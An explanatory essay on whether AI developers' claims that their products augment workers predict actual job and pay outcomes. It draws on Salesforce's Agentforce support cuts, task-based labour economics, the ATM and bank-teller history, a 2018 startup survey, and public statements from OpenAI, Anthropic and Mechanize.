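# Do developers' stated augmentation goals predict whether AI replaces human labour?

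## What the question asks and what the words mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) for the workplace may present a product as help for employees, as a replacement for them, or as both. Economists call it augmentation when a technology makes workers more capable, and automation when a machine takes over something workers used to do. Employees, unions and governments would like to know in advance which products will lead to job losses or lower pay, and the developer's description is often the earliest information they have. Few researchers have directly tested how well that description predicts what happens.

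In September 2024 Salesforce, an American company that mainly sells software for managing customer relations, launched Agentforce, a suite of AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Salesforce (2024) promised that the agents would "augment employees" and free overstretched teams for more valuable work. In the same announcement it said that the agents could make plans and execute them "without requiring human intervention", at prices starting from $2 per conversation. If the manager of a support centre with 100 staff read this in 2024, what could they have concluded about how many of the 100 would still work there in 2026?

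Salesforce is one case, since it installed the product in its own support department. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told *Fortune* that "AI augments people" and that he doubted it would necessarily replace them. Some months later he said on a podcast that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads" (Burleigh, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service*). The company's language did not change much afterwards. In May 2026 its chief digital evangelist, Vala Afshar, told reporters that Salesforce was not building AI "to displace humans" and pointed to 3,000 employees it had moved into sales (Rediff, 2026, *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans*).

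One can read this as a broken promise, or as a kept one if the people who left support found better work inside the company. The disagreement is partly about facts, but mostly it arises because people confuse several questions that the word "augment" leaves open.

### From the promise to the payroll

A developer's stated goal is what it publicly says the product is for. The technical content is what the product can actually do, and how much of that needs a person. Use is what customers hand over to the product once they have bought it. The outcome is what then happens to employment and pay. The stated goal predicts the outcome only to the extent that the goal constrains the technical content, the technical content constrains use, and use constrains the outcome, and each of these connections can fail.

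The words may fit the technology only loosely. At its launch, Agentforce used one verb for an agent that answers customers' service questions, another that contacts sales prospects around the clock, and a coach that stages practice conversations for human salespeople. The presence of a person doesn't settle what kind of technology it is either. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a hypothetical "Aviation Maintenance Automator", a tool with cameras and sensors that talks untrained people through the repair of an aircraft. A person still does the repair, so a salesman could truthfully call the tool an assistant, but its purpose is to make the mechanic's training unnecessary. The three economists expect mechanics' pay to fall even if airlines were to hire more of them.

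Customers may use a product in ways that the developer's description does not determine. Smarsh, which sells software for archiving and monitoring business communications, runs two agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. According to the press release *Smarsh Scales Salesforce's Agentforce After Delivering Strong Customer Support Results* (2026), an agent named Archie has a self-service "deflection rate" of 72%, meaning the share of enquiries settled before they reach an employee. The other agent, Emmy, helps support representatives and saves them more than seven hours per case. Smarsh therefore uses the same platform both to keep work away from its staff and to help them with the work that still reaches them, and the developer's promise does not set the proportions of each.

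An employer that saves seven hours on a case can employ fewer representatives, shorten queues, or deal with problems that nobody had got round to. Salesforce argued at the launch that every company has more work than people to do it, in which case agents would take up the neglected work first. Whether that holds depends on how much more service customers want when it gets cheaper, and on whether the technology creates new tasks for people. A headcount also doesn't show whether people who keep their jobs still have any real say over what the system decides.

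A sincere promise may still forecast badly because it depends on all three connections holding. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). These figures are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to treat evidence about one connection, such as a careful analysis of what a product can do, as evidence about jobs.

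### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a task is a unit of work, such as answering a billing query. Acemoglu and colleagues call tasks the building blocks of work and add that one can define them broadly or narrowly. That makes tasks awkward to count. Handling a complaint might be one task or four (listening, checking the account, deciding on a refund, recording the result), and a machine may be good at only two of the four.

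Most researchers who need a standard list of tasks for the United States use O*NET, the government's database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. The U.S. Department of Labor says the data come from continuing surveys of workers in each occupation, which experts on the occupation supplement in some cases. O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists thirteen tasks for customer service representatives. These include giving information about products, keeping records of conversations, working out charges, settling billing complaints, passing unresolved grievances to other departments, reviewing the terms of insurance policies, trying to sell additional services, and recommending improvements in packaging and shipping. An AI agent that answers routine questions well has taken over part of this work but not the whole job, although an employer with many representatives may be able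 to divide the remaining work among fewer of them.

Automation and augmentation are easiest to tell apart one task at a time. Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, as when an AI agent finds a duplicate charge and refunds it without a representative seeing the case. Augmentation means that a technology makes a worker more capable, or the worker's output more valuable, while the person still does the work. An example is software that finds the contract and suggests an answer, but leaves the representative to decide what to tell the customer. Both can happen in the same job within the same hour. Acemoglu and colleagues use a narrower term, "labor-augmenting", for technologies that make workers more effective at the tasks they already do. Their example is an electrician's electric cable stripper, which they contrast with a robot that installs the cable. They concede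 that most real technologies mix several types.

Developers often use "augmentation" in a wider sense, which causes much confusion. Afshar explained that augmentation at Salesforce meant digital technology would do the repetitive tasks and people would move to creative and strategic ones. Judged task by task, this is automation, and it helps the worker only if the more interesting work exists, the same worker gets it, and it pays at least as well. The developer controls none of these conditions at a customer's firm.

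Substitution means that employers need less human labour because of a technology, whatever anyone called the technology beforehand. Economists would say that labour demand, the amount of human work employers want to buy at a given wage, has fallen. Automating a task is not by itself substitution, because the employer may want more of the remaining tasks. Substitution can also happen without dismissals, because a department shrinks if it does not replace people who leave. A Salesforce spokesperson, for example, told *Fortune* that the company no longer needed to fill support engineers' posts when they fell vacant.

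Exposure is a score for how far a technology overlaps with the tasks of an occupation. If a rater judged that an AI system could do or speed up eight of the representative's thirteen tasks, a simple exposure score would be 8/13, or about 0.62. The score would be the same whether the system did those eight tasks alone or helped a person do them. It does not measure what employers will decide, so it cannot be used by itself to predict whether jobs will grow or shrink.

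On a sceptical view, all such sorting is less informative than it looks. The economist Joshua Gans, replying to Acemoglu and colleagues, objected to their treatment of an AI tool for teachers. They had counted it as good for teachers because it could let them do more sophisticated work and would require new expertise. Gans answered that the tool might equally allow more people to teach well, which would make good teaching less scarce and could lower experienced teachers' earnings. He argued more generally that it is hard to judge technologies and predict their consequences. If economists can disagree about a tool whose workings they can examine, one reassuring verb in a press release deserves less confidence. The verb could still be useful as a weak signal, provided that someone checks how weak it is.

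### What it takes for a statement to predict

A statement counts as a prediction only if it comes before the outcome. Salesforce's 2024 launch promise counts for its support staff because it came before the department shrank. Afshar's remarks of May 2026 came too late to count. They describe what the company had already done, and may also forecast what comes next.

Stated goals can predict replacement only if they also differ between developers, or at least between products. If every developer promises augmentation, the promise cannot predict which products cut labour, even if every developer is honest. Real differences can be hard to find. When Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it would buy Fin, another maker of customer-service agents, it said that Fin's agent resolves complex queries "end-to-end", which leaves no obvious place for a human helper. But in September Salesforce (2026)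 used almost the same phrase for Agentforce on its home page, near the slogan "Same team" and a line about people and agents working as one. A researcher has to decide which of these sentences is the stated goal, and should do so before looking at the employment figures.

Finally, the statements have to sort products better than guessing would. If 60 out of 100 products lead employers to cut labour, someone who knows only that figure and guesses "cuts" every time will be right 60 times. The table shows three ways developers' labels might correspond to the same 60 cuts.

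| | Cuts among products presented as help | Cuts among products presented as replacement | Correct forecasts if one believes every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels carry no information | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 42 of 100 |
| Labels carry a little | 50 of 90 (56%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 50 of 100 |
| Labels carry a lot | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 80 of 100 |

In the middle row, the label is informative, because every product that its developer presented as a replacement led to cuts. Yet a reader who believed all the labels would predict cuts less accurately than one who ignored them, and learning that a product was labelled "augmentation" would lower the estimated chance of cuts only from 60% to 56%. A study can therefore find an association between labels and outcomes that is of almost no use to a worker whose employer has bought an "assistant". Salesforce alone cannot settle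 the question, because it is one company and a comparison needs developers who described their products differently.

A stated goal can predict an outcome without causing it. It might predict well because developers know what they have built and describe it accurately, in which case changing the description would change nothing. The goal might also affect the outcome, if engineers design towards it or if customers organise their departments around the product as advertised. Or a third factor might produce both the goal and the outcome. For example, a developer whose customers are growing fast may find it natural to talk about augmentation, and those customers would have kept hiring anyway. The difference doesn't matter to a worker who only wants a forecast, but it matters to a government that wants to protect jobs by persuading developers to adopt augmentation goals, because that policy works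 only if the goals affect the outcome. The policy might even make stated goals worse predictors, since developers who benefit from stating augmentation goals will all learn to do so.

Substitution means that a technology causes demand for labour to fall, so measuring it requires comparing what the employer did with what it would have done without the technology. Benioff credited AI agents with the smaller support department and may well be right, but he also sells the agents, and claims about how much work they took over help advertise them. Sales, interest rates and reorganisations also affect a firm's headcount over two years, and before-and-after figures from one department cannot separate their effects from those of AI.

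### Tasks, workers, occupations, firms and economies

Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on what we count. If we count tasks, Salesforce's case looks like plain automation. In an undated account of its reorganisation, Salesforce reports that Agentforce has handled 2.6 million customer conversations on its help site and now resolves 63% of customers' questions, with satisfaction scores about the same as those of human staff.

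Outcomes for individual workers were mixed. Some support engineers moved to a team that evaluates the agents' answers, so they stayed employed and presumably kept an income. In September 2025 Salesforce reported hundreds of such moves, compared with a reduction of about 4,000 support roles. Afshar's later figure of 3,000 covers people who moved into sales from several parts of the business, so one cannot simply subtract it from the 4,000. No count of displaced workers includes the people Salesforce would otherwise have hired into support.

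An occupation can shrink while the people in it do well, for example when customer service representatives become salespeople. It can also have many job openings while it shrinks, because employers must replace those who leave. O*NET OnLine lists 2,814,000 customer service representatives in the US in 2024 and projects a decline by 2034, but it also projects 341,700 openings. The official definition of the occupation excludes people whose main duty is technical support, so some of Salesforce's support engineers would probably be classified elsewhere, and a fall in their numbers would not show up in the figures for customer service representatives.

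Salesforce says it has reshaped its overall workforce rather than reduced it. The support team shrank through attrition and redeployment, other functions grew, and the company hired thousands of people in a year. Hiring figures alone can't establish growth, because they don't count the people who left. If the claim is true, Agentforce replaced labour in one department but not in the company as a whole. Replacement can also be measured by the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. A firm that replaces many support staff with fewer, more expensive engineers may have a smaller headcount and an unchanged wage bill.

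None of this is decisive for a whole economy. Even if all 4,000 jobs had been in the United States, they would amount to only about 0.14 per cent of the country's customer service representatives. The effect at that scale depends on what thousands of other employers do with similar products, whether firms that adopt them take business and jobs from firms that don't, and where people who would once have answered the phones find work instead.

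## Why helping workers can cut jobs and replacing tasks can add them

An employer that no longer needs people for one task may need more of them for another. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model production as a range of tasks, each of which a firm gives to either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work (the displacement effect). The machine also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on other things, and firms need more people for the tasks machines still can't do (the productivity effect). Firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Salesforce's team for evaluating its AI agents' answers is a small example.

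New tasks always raise labour demand in this model, but automation raises it only if the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect. Mediocre machines may well be the worst for workers, because replacing people with a machine that costs almost as much as they do eliminates their work but barely lowers prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo use industry data to attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

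Nobody knows exactly how fast new tasks arrive. David Autor and several co-authors estimated from census job titles that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had a kind of job that did not exist in 1940. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares this result with figures for single decades. In Autor's data, titles added during the previous decade made up 3.8% of work in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000. In an earlier count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used different catalogues of titles, the share fell from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same period. In both counts, new work is substantial over a lifetime. But the new titles may take decades to appear and may go to other people, so they are little help to someone who loses a job this year.

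### The same headcount under either label

Suppose a company answers customers' queries for other firms, charges by the query and employs 100 people. It buys a tool that lets each of them answer 25% more queries. The number of jobs then depends on how many more queries clients will pay for when the price drops. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%.

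The tool raises output per worker, *A*, from 1 to 1.25. If labour is the company's only cost, wages do not change, and competition forces the company to pass on the whole saving, the price is proportional to 1/*A*, so it falls by 20%. If the elasticity, *e*, is also the same at every price, the number of queries that clients buy is proportional to *A*^*e*. Each worker handles *A* queries, so the number of workers is proportional to *A*^*e*/*A* = *A*^(*e* − 1).

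At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by about 11%, because 1.25^(−0.5) is about 0.89. At an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and at 2 it rises by 25%. The table gives these results as numbers of workers and also shows what happens if clients receive only half of the saving, or none.

| Elasticity | Queries sold (100 before), whole saving passed on | Staff, whole saving passed on | Staff, half passed on | Staff, none passed on |
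|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 | 84 | 80 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 89 | 80 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 | 99 | 80 |

The company could instead buy a machine that takes over a fifth of everyone's work, such as the eight hours a week each person spends looking up accounts, at negligible cost. Work that used to fill 40 hours would then take 32, so someone who spends all 40 hours on the remaining tasks would get through 40/32 = 1.25 times as many queries. *A* is again 1.25, and every number in the table stays the same. The first vendor could truthfully call its product augmentation and the second would have to call its product automation, but the company would end up with the same 89, 100 or 125 people with either product.

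The example is simplified. A company that wants 25 more people may have to offer higher wages to get them, in which case its price falls by less and it hires fewer. If software fees take up half of the saving, only the other half can reach clients, so the "half passed on" column applies even under perfect competition. A firm without serious competitors may keep most of the saving as profit. A single firm also usually faces a higher elasticity than its whole industry does, because it can win customers from its rivals when it cuts its price. This is one reason to be cautious when interpreting evidence from firms that adopt AI.

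The symmetry between the labels also fails when a machine does nearly all the work. If it takes over a share *s* of the work, output per worker becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times its original level, which grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. With an elasticity above 1, the formula would give ever more jobs as *s* rises, even though no jobs remain when *s* reaches 1. Real demand stops responding to lower prices long before that, since people would make only so many helpline calls even if support were free.

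Still, demand can grow enough to add jobs even when each unit of output needs much less labour. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. If each yard took a fiftieth of the labour, the factories' output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Lower prices explain much of that growth, although a growing population would have bought more cloth anyway. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives a similar example of a technology that most people would call augmentation. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers per hour, and air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. In both cases the number of jobs depended on how much more people bought, even though the looms replaced most of the weaver's work and the jets still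 needed pilots.

### Which tasks the machine takes

The worked example holds wages fixed, so it cannot show what happens to pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay depends on whether a machine takes over the hard parts of a job or the easy ones. They assume that workers can do every task at or below their level of expertise and none above it, and that they must be able to do all the tasks that remain in their occupation. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can ask for higher pay. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do what is left, so the occupation grows and its pay falls.

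Their main example is a pair of office jobs that computers transformed in apparently similar ways. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding work, such as checking goods against specifications and computing prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers look bad for accounting clerks and good for inventory clerks by headcount, but the reverse by hourly pay. If hours per worker did not change, the total wage bill fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

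Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 occupations. They compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018, using software to match tasks by meaning because the two lists describe the same work in different words. They judged how much expertise a task needs by the vocabulary of its description, treating rare words found mainly in one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, as a sign of specialised knowledge. In occupations that lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, relative to other occupations. The opposite happened in those that lost hard tasks or gained easy ones. The number of tasks mattered separately, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those that lost them.

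The pattern in the data is clearer than the reason for it. In Autor and Thompson's model, the number of accounting clerks fell because fewer people could do the harder job. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation, that clerks became faster and fewer were needed to meet demand. Their model excludes this by assuming an elasticity above 1. If the second explanation is right, accounting clerks belong in the top row of the table.

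In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a less technical essay, Autor and Thompson apply the argument to AI. A support centre shows why the argument is a problem for anyone who relies on labels. If an AI agent settles the simple billing questions, the remaining representatives spend their days on disputes, and the employer may have to pay more for people who handle them well. Software that gives representatives the answer to every difficult question would instead lower pay, like the aircraft-repair tool that makes a mechanic's training unnecessary. Yet a vendor would more naturally sell this second product as an assistant.

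### Whether the engineers' aim matters

Developers' aims may still matter. A developer who sets out to replace people may build different machines from one who sets out to help them, and the difference could add up over decades. Brynjolfsson thinks it does, and argues that the ambition to match human abilities leads towards machines that substitute for workers. His title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers are mistaken for a person's.

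Brynjolfsson's argument is about power as well as pay. As long as useful knowledge is in workers' heads, employers can't take it from them, and the workers can insist on a share of what they produce. Once the knowledge is built into a machine, whoever owns the machine owns the knowledge too. The wealth from a fully automated economy could in principle be shared widely, but he points out that people who were no longer needed would be badly placed to object if the sharing stopped. He does not think most past technology worked this way. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and he credits this mainly to machines that made an hour of work more valuable.

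Brynjolfsson worries that the incentives now lean too far towards automation. A research team that copies a human skill knows in advance that the task is possible, because people already do it. A manager can use a machine for one task, measure the result and cut the largest item in the budget without redesigning the business. Nobody's accounts include the costs to a dismissed worker's family and town. Brynjolfsson considers this wasteful as well as unjust. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their herding, pottery and bloodletting, he argues, they would have had a life of leisure but would still have used clay pots and lacked modern medicine.

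Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, writing with Autor, reach a similar conclusion. They blame the incentives of firms and developers, the tendency of research to continue along its existing path, and an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that are better than people at everything. They sort technologies into five types: those that make workers more effective, make machines more effective, automate tasks, spread expertise to less expert people, or create new tasks. They consider only the last type unambiguously good for workers. So even these defenders of augmentation do not regard a tool that makes people faster at their present work as safe for jobs, and the top row of the table shows why.

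They also have a practical argument for building helpers. A machine that automates a task has to be nearly flawless before it can run unsupervised, but a helper is useful long before that. A stethoscope, for example, is useful even though it doesn't make the diagnosis. Unlike the argument about incentives, this one weakens as AI systems become more reliable.

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that the technical aim is the wrong thing to look at. They do not object to research that aims to help people, but they say that a machine designed to copy one human task can raise the value of other tasks and of other people's skills. They argue that the effect on inequality depends mostly "on which workers have tasks that get automated". For example, satellite navigation automates route-finding, which London's taxi drivers spend years learning, and so lets very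 many people who can drive but do not know the streets earn money by driving. This makes the taxi drivers' skill less valuable and the other drivers' skill more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues use the term "Turing Transformation" for this kind of change, in which automation widens the pool of people who can do a job, raises labour income and may reduce inequality.

They acknowledge that this does not always happen. The Brookings version of their paper opens with Almon Strowger, a 19th-century undertaker who, the story goes, suspected a telephone operator of sending his customers to her husband's rival business. Strowger wanted to get rid of operators, so he invented a switch that connected calls automatically, and an occupation that once employed more than 200,000 Americans almost disappeared.

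The two camps disagree partly about what a good outcome is. Inventory clerks are a fair test case. Computers took over the expert part of their work, employment in the occupation grew by nearly a million, and pay fell by 13%. Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human expertise more valuable, and the clerks' computers did not meet that definition. They did rather well if the standard is opportunity for people without much training, although the lower pay is hard to reconcile with the rising incomes that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb hope for.

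Researchers could, in principle, test the factual part of the disagreement by comparing AI systems that developers designed to match people at existing tasks with systems designed to let people do new things, and following workers in all occupations for ten or fifteen years. If demand for labour and workers' share of income held up just as well after the first kind of system, Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and Johnson would be wrong about the importance of developers' aims. Growth in a single occupation would not be enough to show this, because the workers it took on might have lost better jobs elsewhere.

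Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would be wrong if systems designed to match human abilities regularly lowered total labour income, including the income of people who gained access to new work. They would also be wrong if the designers' aim still helped predict the outcome once researchers knew which workers' tasks the system had taken over. The loss of one occupation would not refute them, since they give such an example themselves. Nobody has run this comparison. The closest available evidence comes from research on patents, discussed in a later section, which shows that automation can accompany rising employment.

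The aim in dispute is the engineers', which a sales brochure may not reflect.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

The cash machine is the best-known case of a machine that took over people's tasks without taking their jobs. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970 to pay out cash and accept deposits, which were two of a teller's most common tasks. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000, according to econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). In a 2011 interview, President Obama mentioned cash machines as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers, and *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), on the blog Conversable Economist, used his remark to introduce figures showing that teller numbers had risen.

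Bessen gives two reasons. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because a teller who knew the customers could sell them loans and other services.

By his figures, a bank that needs 13 tellers per branch instead of 20 must have 54% more branches to employ the same number. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, which on these averages alone would have offset most of the loss and left about 7% fewer urban teller jobs. Lower branch costs were only one reason for the expansion. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, connect it with deregulation, which set off a wave of bank mergers and acquisitions in the 1980s and 1990s. Without deregulation,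 the same machines might have reduced the number of tellers much sooner.

Obama was wrong about the preceding decades, but the decline he described had begun by the time of his interview in June 2011. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of tellers rose from 526,750 in its 2002 survey to 607,960 in May 2007, then fell to 544,150 in May 2011 and 423,570 in May 2020, 30% below the 2007 figure. Full-time tellers, whom a different survey counts, fell from 342,000 in 2007 to 183,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026).

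Cash machines probably did not cause most of the fall in teller jobs. The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the closures to customers taking up mobile banking and moving their savings to whichever bank paid the best rate. Cash machines had taken over part of a teller's work at the branch, but mobile banking gave customers a reason not to go there. With fewer visits, banks could no longer offset having fewer tellers per branch by opening more branches.

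As the number of tellers fell, their median hourly pay rose 88%, from $11.02 in 2007 to $20.69 in 2025, while consumer prices rose by a little over half. Accounting clerks also became fewer and better paid. This pattern fits the idea that machines took the simpler transactions and left the harder ones to tellers, but higher minimum wages and a general shortage of workers after the pandemic could also have produced it.

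In *Tellers*, its current occupational guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts teller employment at 339,200 in 2025 and projects a fall to 294,500 by 2035. One reason it gives is a new generation of cash machines that can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes. The bureau expects these machines to make tellers more productive and free them for the most complex customer service, and therefore expects banks to need fewer tellers.

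## What developers say their products are for

In *The Business of AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018) asked young AI companies what their products did for customers, and nearly all claimed to make people more capable. Marketing claims could help workers judge their prospects even if they simplified the engineers' aims, but they would have to differ between products, and most of these were much the same.

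### The 2018 startup survey

Bessen and colleagues contacted 1,246 companies that had raised money and mentioned artificial intelligence in their descriptions on Crunchbase, a database of startups. Only 103 (8.3%) replied. The researchers found more respondents through a startup incubator, another team's list of machine-learning companies and a newsletter, which brought the total to 179. The Crunchbase firms that replied did not differ significantly from the rest in age, size or funding, but they might still have held different views about jobs. About a third of all respondents were still building or testing their product, so some were probably guessing about its effect on customers.

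The researchers expected startups to play down job losses if asked about them directly, for fear of damaging the industry's reputation. So they asked the startups to rate many benefits that might persuade a customer to buy, including lower labour costs. They also asked which occupations gained or lost jobs at customers' firms, rather than whether the product eliminated jobs.

Of the startups, 98% strongly agreed that their product had at least one of the listed benefits that Bessen and colleagues counted as enhancing human capabilities. Only 55% strongly agreed that it automated routine tasks or reduced labour costs, the two benefits counted as replacing labour. The researchers concluded that AI was much more about enhancing people than replacing them. That reading is generous because most of the other items on the list counted as enhancement, which gave startups more chances to claim it.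 One of the most common "enhancements" was the ability to make predictions or decisions, which software that approved loans without anyone's help would also have.

Since 98% of developers claimed enhancement, the claim can barely separate one product from another. Fewer firms answered the question about jobs. Of those that did, 46% said their products both created and destroyed jobs at customers' firms, 28% said they only destroyed jobs and 26% said they only created them, so 74% expected at least some losses. If the same firms had answered both questions, at least 72% would have claimed enhancement while expecting some job losses (98 + 74 − 100). Learning that a particular startup claimed enhancement would then barely change the chance that it expected job losses, from 74% to somewhere between 73% (72/98) and 76% (74/98).

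The replacement claim varied more, so it might be more useful. About three quarters of the startups that sold to agriculture, manufacturing, utilities or transport made it, compared with fewer than half of the others. But the absence of the claim was not strong evidence that jobs were safe. On the same assumption about who answered, at least 19% of startups (74 − 55) expected job losses at their customers without strongly agreeing that they replaced labour.

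A startup could give both answers honestly. While testing the questionnaire, the researchers interviewed one startup whose software found contact details for possible customers. Its clients needed fewer clerks to search for the details and more salespeople to use them. Across the survey, startups tended to expect more professional, managerial and sales jobs, and fewer clerical, manual and front-line service jobs. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some startups may have made the effect on jobs sound better than it was. If so, the share of products that destroyed jobs somewhere was higher than 74%.

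### OpenAI's changing account of work

The survey took place four years before ChatGPT. A few large developers now make the models that many smaller companies build their products on, and these developers often talk about work.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that wanted only to help workers would have little reason to measure its progress by whether AI outperforms them, although the definition doesn't require employers to replace anyone.

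Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described AI's consequences for workers in several ways. According to *AI's big messaging pivot*, an essay in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he warned in 2014 of "a new idle class" and wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. By 2024 he did not fear that people would run out of things to do, although he thought those things might not look like "real jobs" to people today.

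Sam Altman's tone shifted again during 2026. In February he said that AI would soon do a chief executive's work better than he could, "certainly me" (Jake Angelo, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, *Fortune*, 2026). In late May he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, which had not disappeared as fast as he had feared, and that he did not expect a "jobs apocalypse" (*OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, Claims Journal, 2026). He also wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* discussed the post alongside a wave of layoffs. By July he was predicting that people would be "much busier" than they had expected and that AI would never shorten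 the working week (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, 2026).

Some of these remarks are forecasts and others are goals. A forecast can change for good reasons, and Altman gave one. He had let an AI answer his messages, noticed how much people cared about dealing with a person, and gone back to answering some himself. This is thin evidence about entry-level jobs, and he cited no employment figures, but it is not hypocritical to change one's mind about the labour market. The post on X, however, states a goal for what OpenAI is trying to build, and that goal has to fit with the company's others.

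In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. The first of the three main goals in the same post is to build an automated AI researcher. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, working with its own researchers. The two statements are compatible only because the first rules out so little. Even a company that wanted to automate nine jobs in ten could truthfully make it.

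OpenAI also uses the term AGI less than it did. By Noahpinion's count, the term appears twice in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, compared with twelve times in the charter. In the new document, Altman writes about empowering people and does not repeat the definition of AGI based on outperforming them at work. But he adds that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the wealth. Such models would be less urgent if he expected AI mostly to help people do the jobs they already have.

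### Warnings, open ambitions and a product name

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been the most outspoken industry leader in predicting job losses. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This was a warning, not a stated goal. Noahpinion interprets Anthropic's position as a belief that the technology is coming anyway and that governments should prepare for its effects, but notes that people who don't share this belief will hear a threat. Anyone using Anthropic's statements as predictions has to choose between what the company says a product is for and what its chief executive expects to happen.

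Mechanize states its aim more clearly. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a startup that would enable "the full automation of the economy". It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks, such as adding a feature to a program, and receive grades used as training rewards. The founders measured their market by total wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. A company whose tools raised every worker's output by a tenth could not reasonably count all wages as its market.

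Six months later, in the essay *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the choice between assisting workers and automating their jobs a false one. In their example, a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Because the robots are so much more productive, they argue, someone will develop them whatever anyone else decides. They cite inventions that several people made independently, such as the telephone and the jet engine, as evidence that technologies emerge once their prerequisites exist.

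These examples are better evidence that inventions are hard to prevent than that nobody can influence their form. Even so, the founders expect AI to augment workers in the short run, rather than immediately replace them en masse, because its abilities are still limited. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* compares AI-written code with compilers, which produce nearly all machine code today but haven't eliminated programmers. A company that openly aims at full automation and one that promises augmentation may therefore predict much the same thing for a given job over the next few years.

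Employers may also never see a developer's stated goal. Mechanize supplies AI laboratories, not employers. A laboratory could train a model in Mechanize's simulated offices and then sell the model to employers as an assistant, without mentioning automation.

Microsoft calls its AI assistants Copilot, which suggests that the user is meant to remain in charge (a later section covers Microsoft's draft rules on human control). The name doesn't indicate how many workers a company will need after buying the product.

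### Who the statements are for

Developers address audiences who want different things. Lower labour costs can be a reason for customers to buy, which is why Bessen and colleagues list them as a benefit. Investors want to know how much money a product could make, which Mechanize's wage figures indicate. The later essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job, so it was partly meant to recruit people who find full automation exciting.

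Companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 69,800 words to risks, about 30% of the document, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). It lists job displacement as a possible cost to Anthropic. It also warns that the company's own public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean who keeps a register of harms from AI, objects that the prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but not everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second statement for the public. The prospectus may still be useful to workers, because a company has a legal reason not to leave out serious risks.

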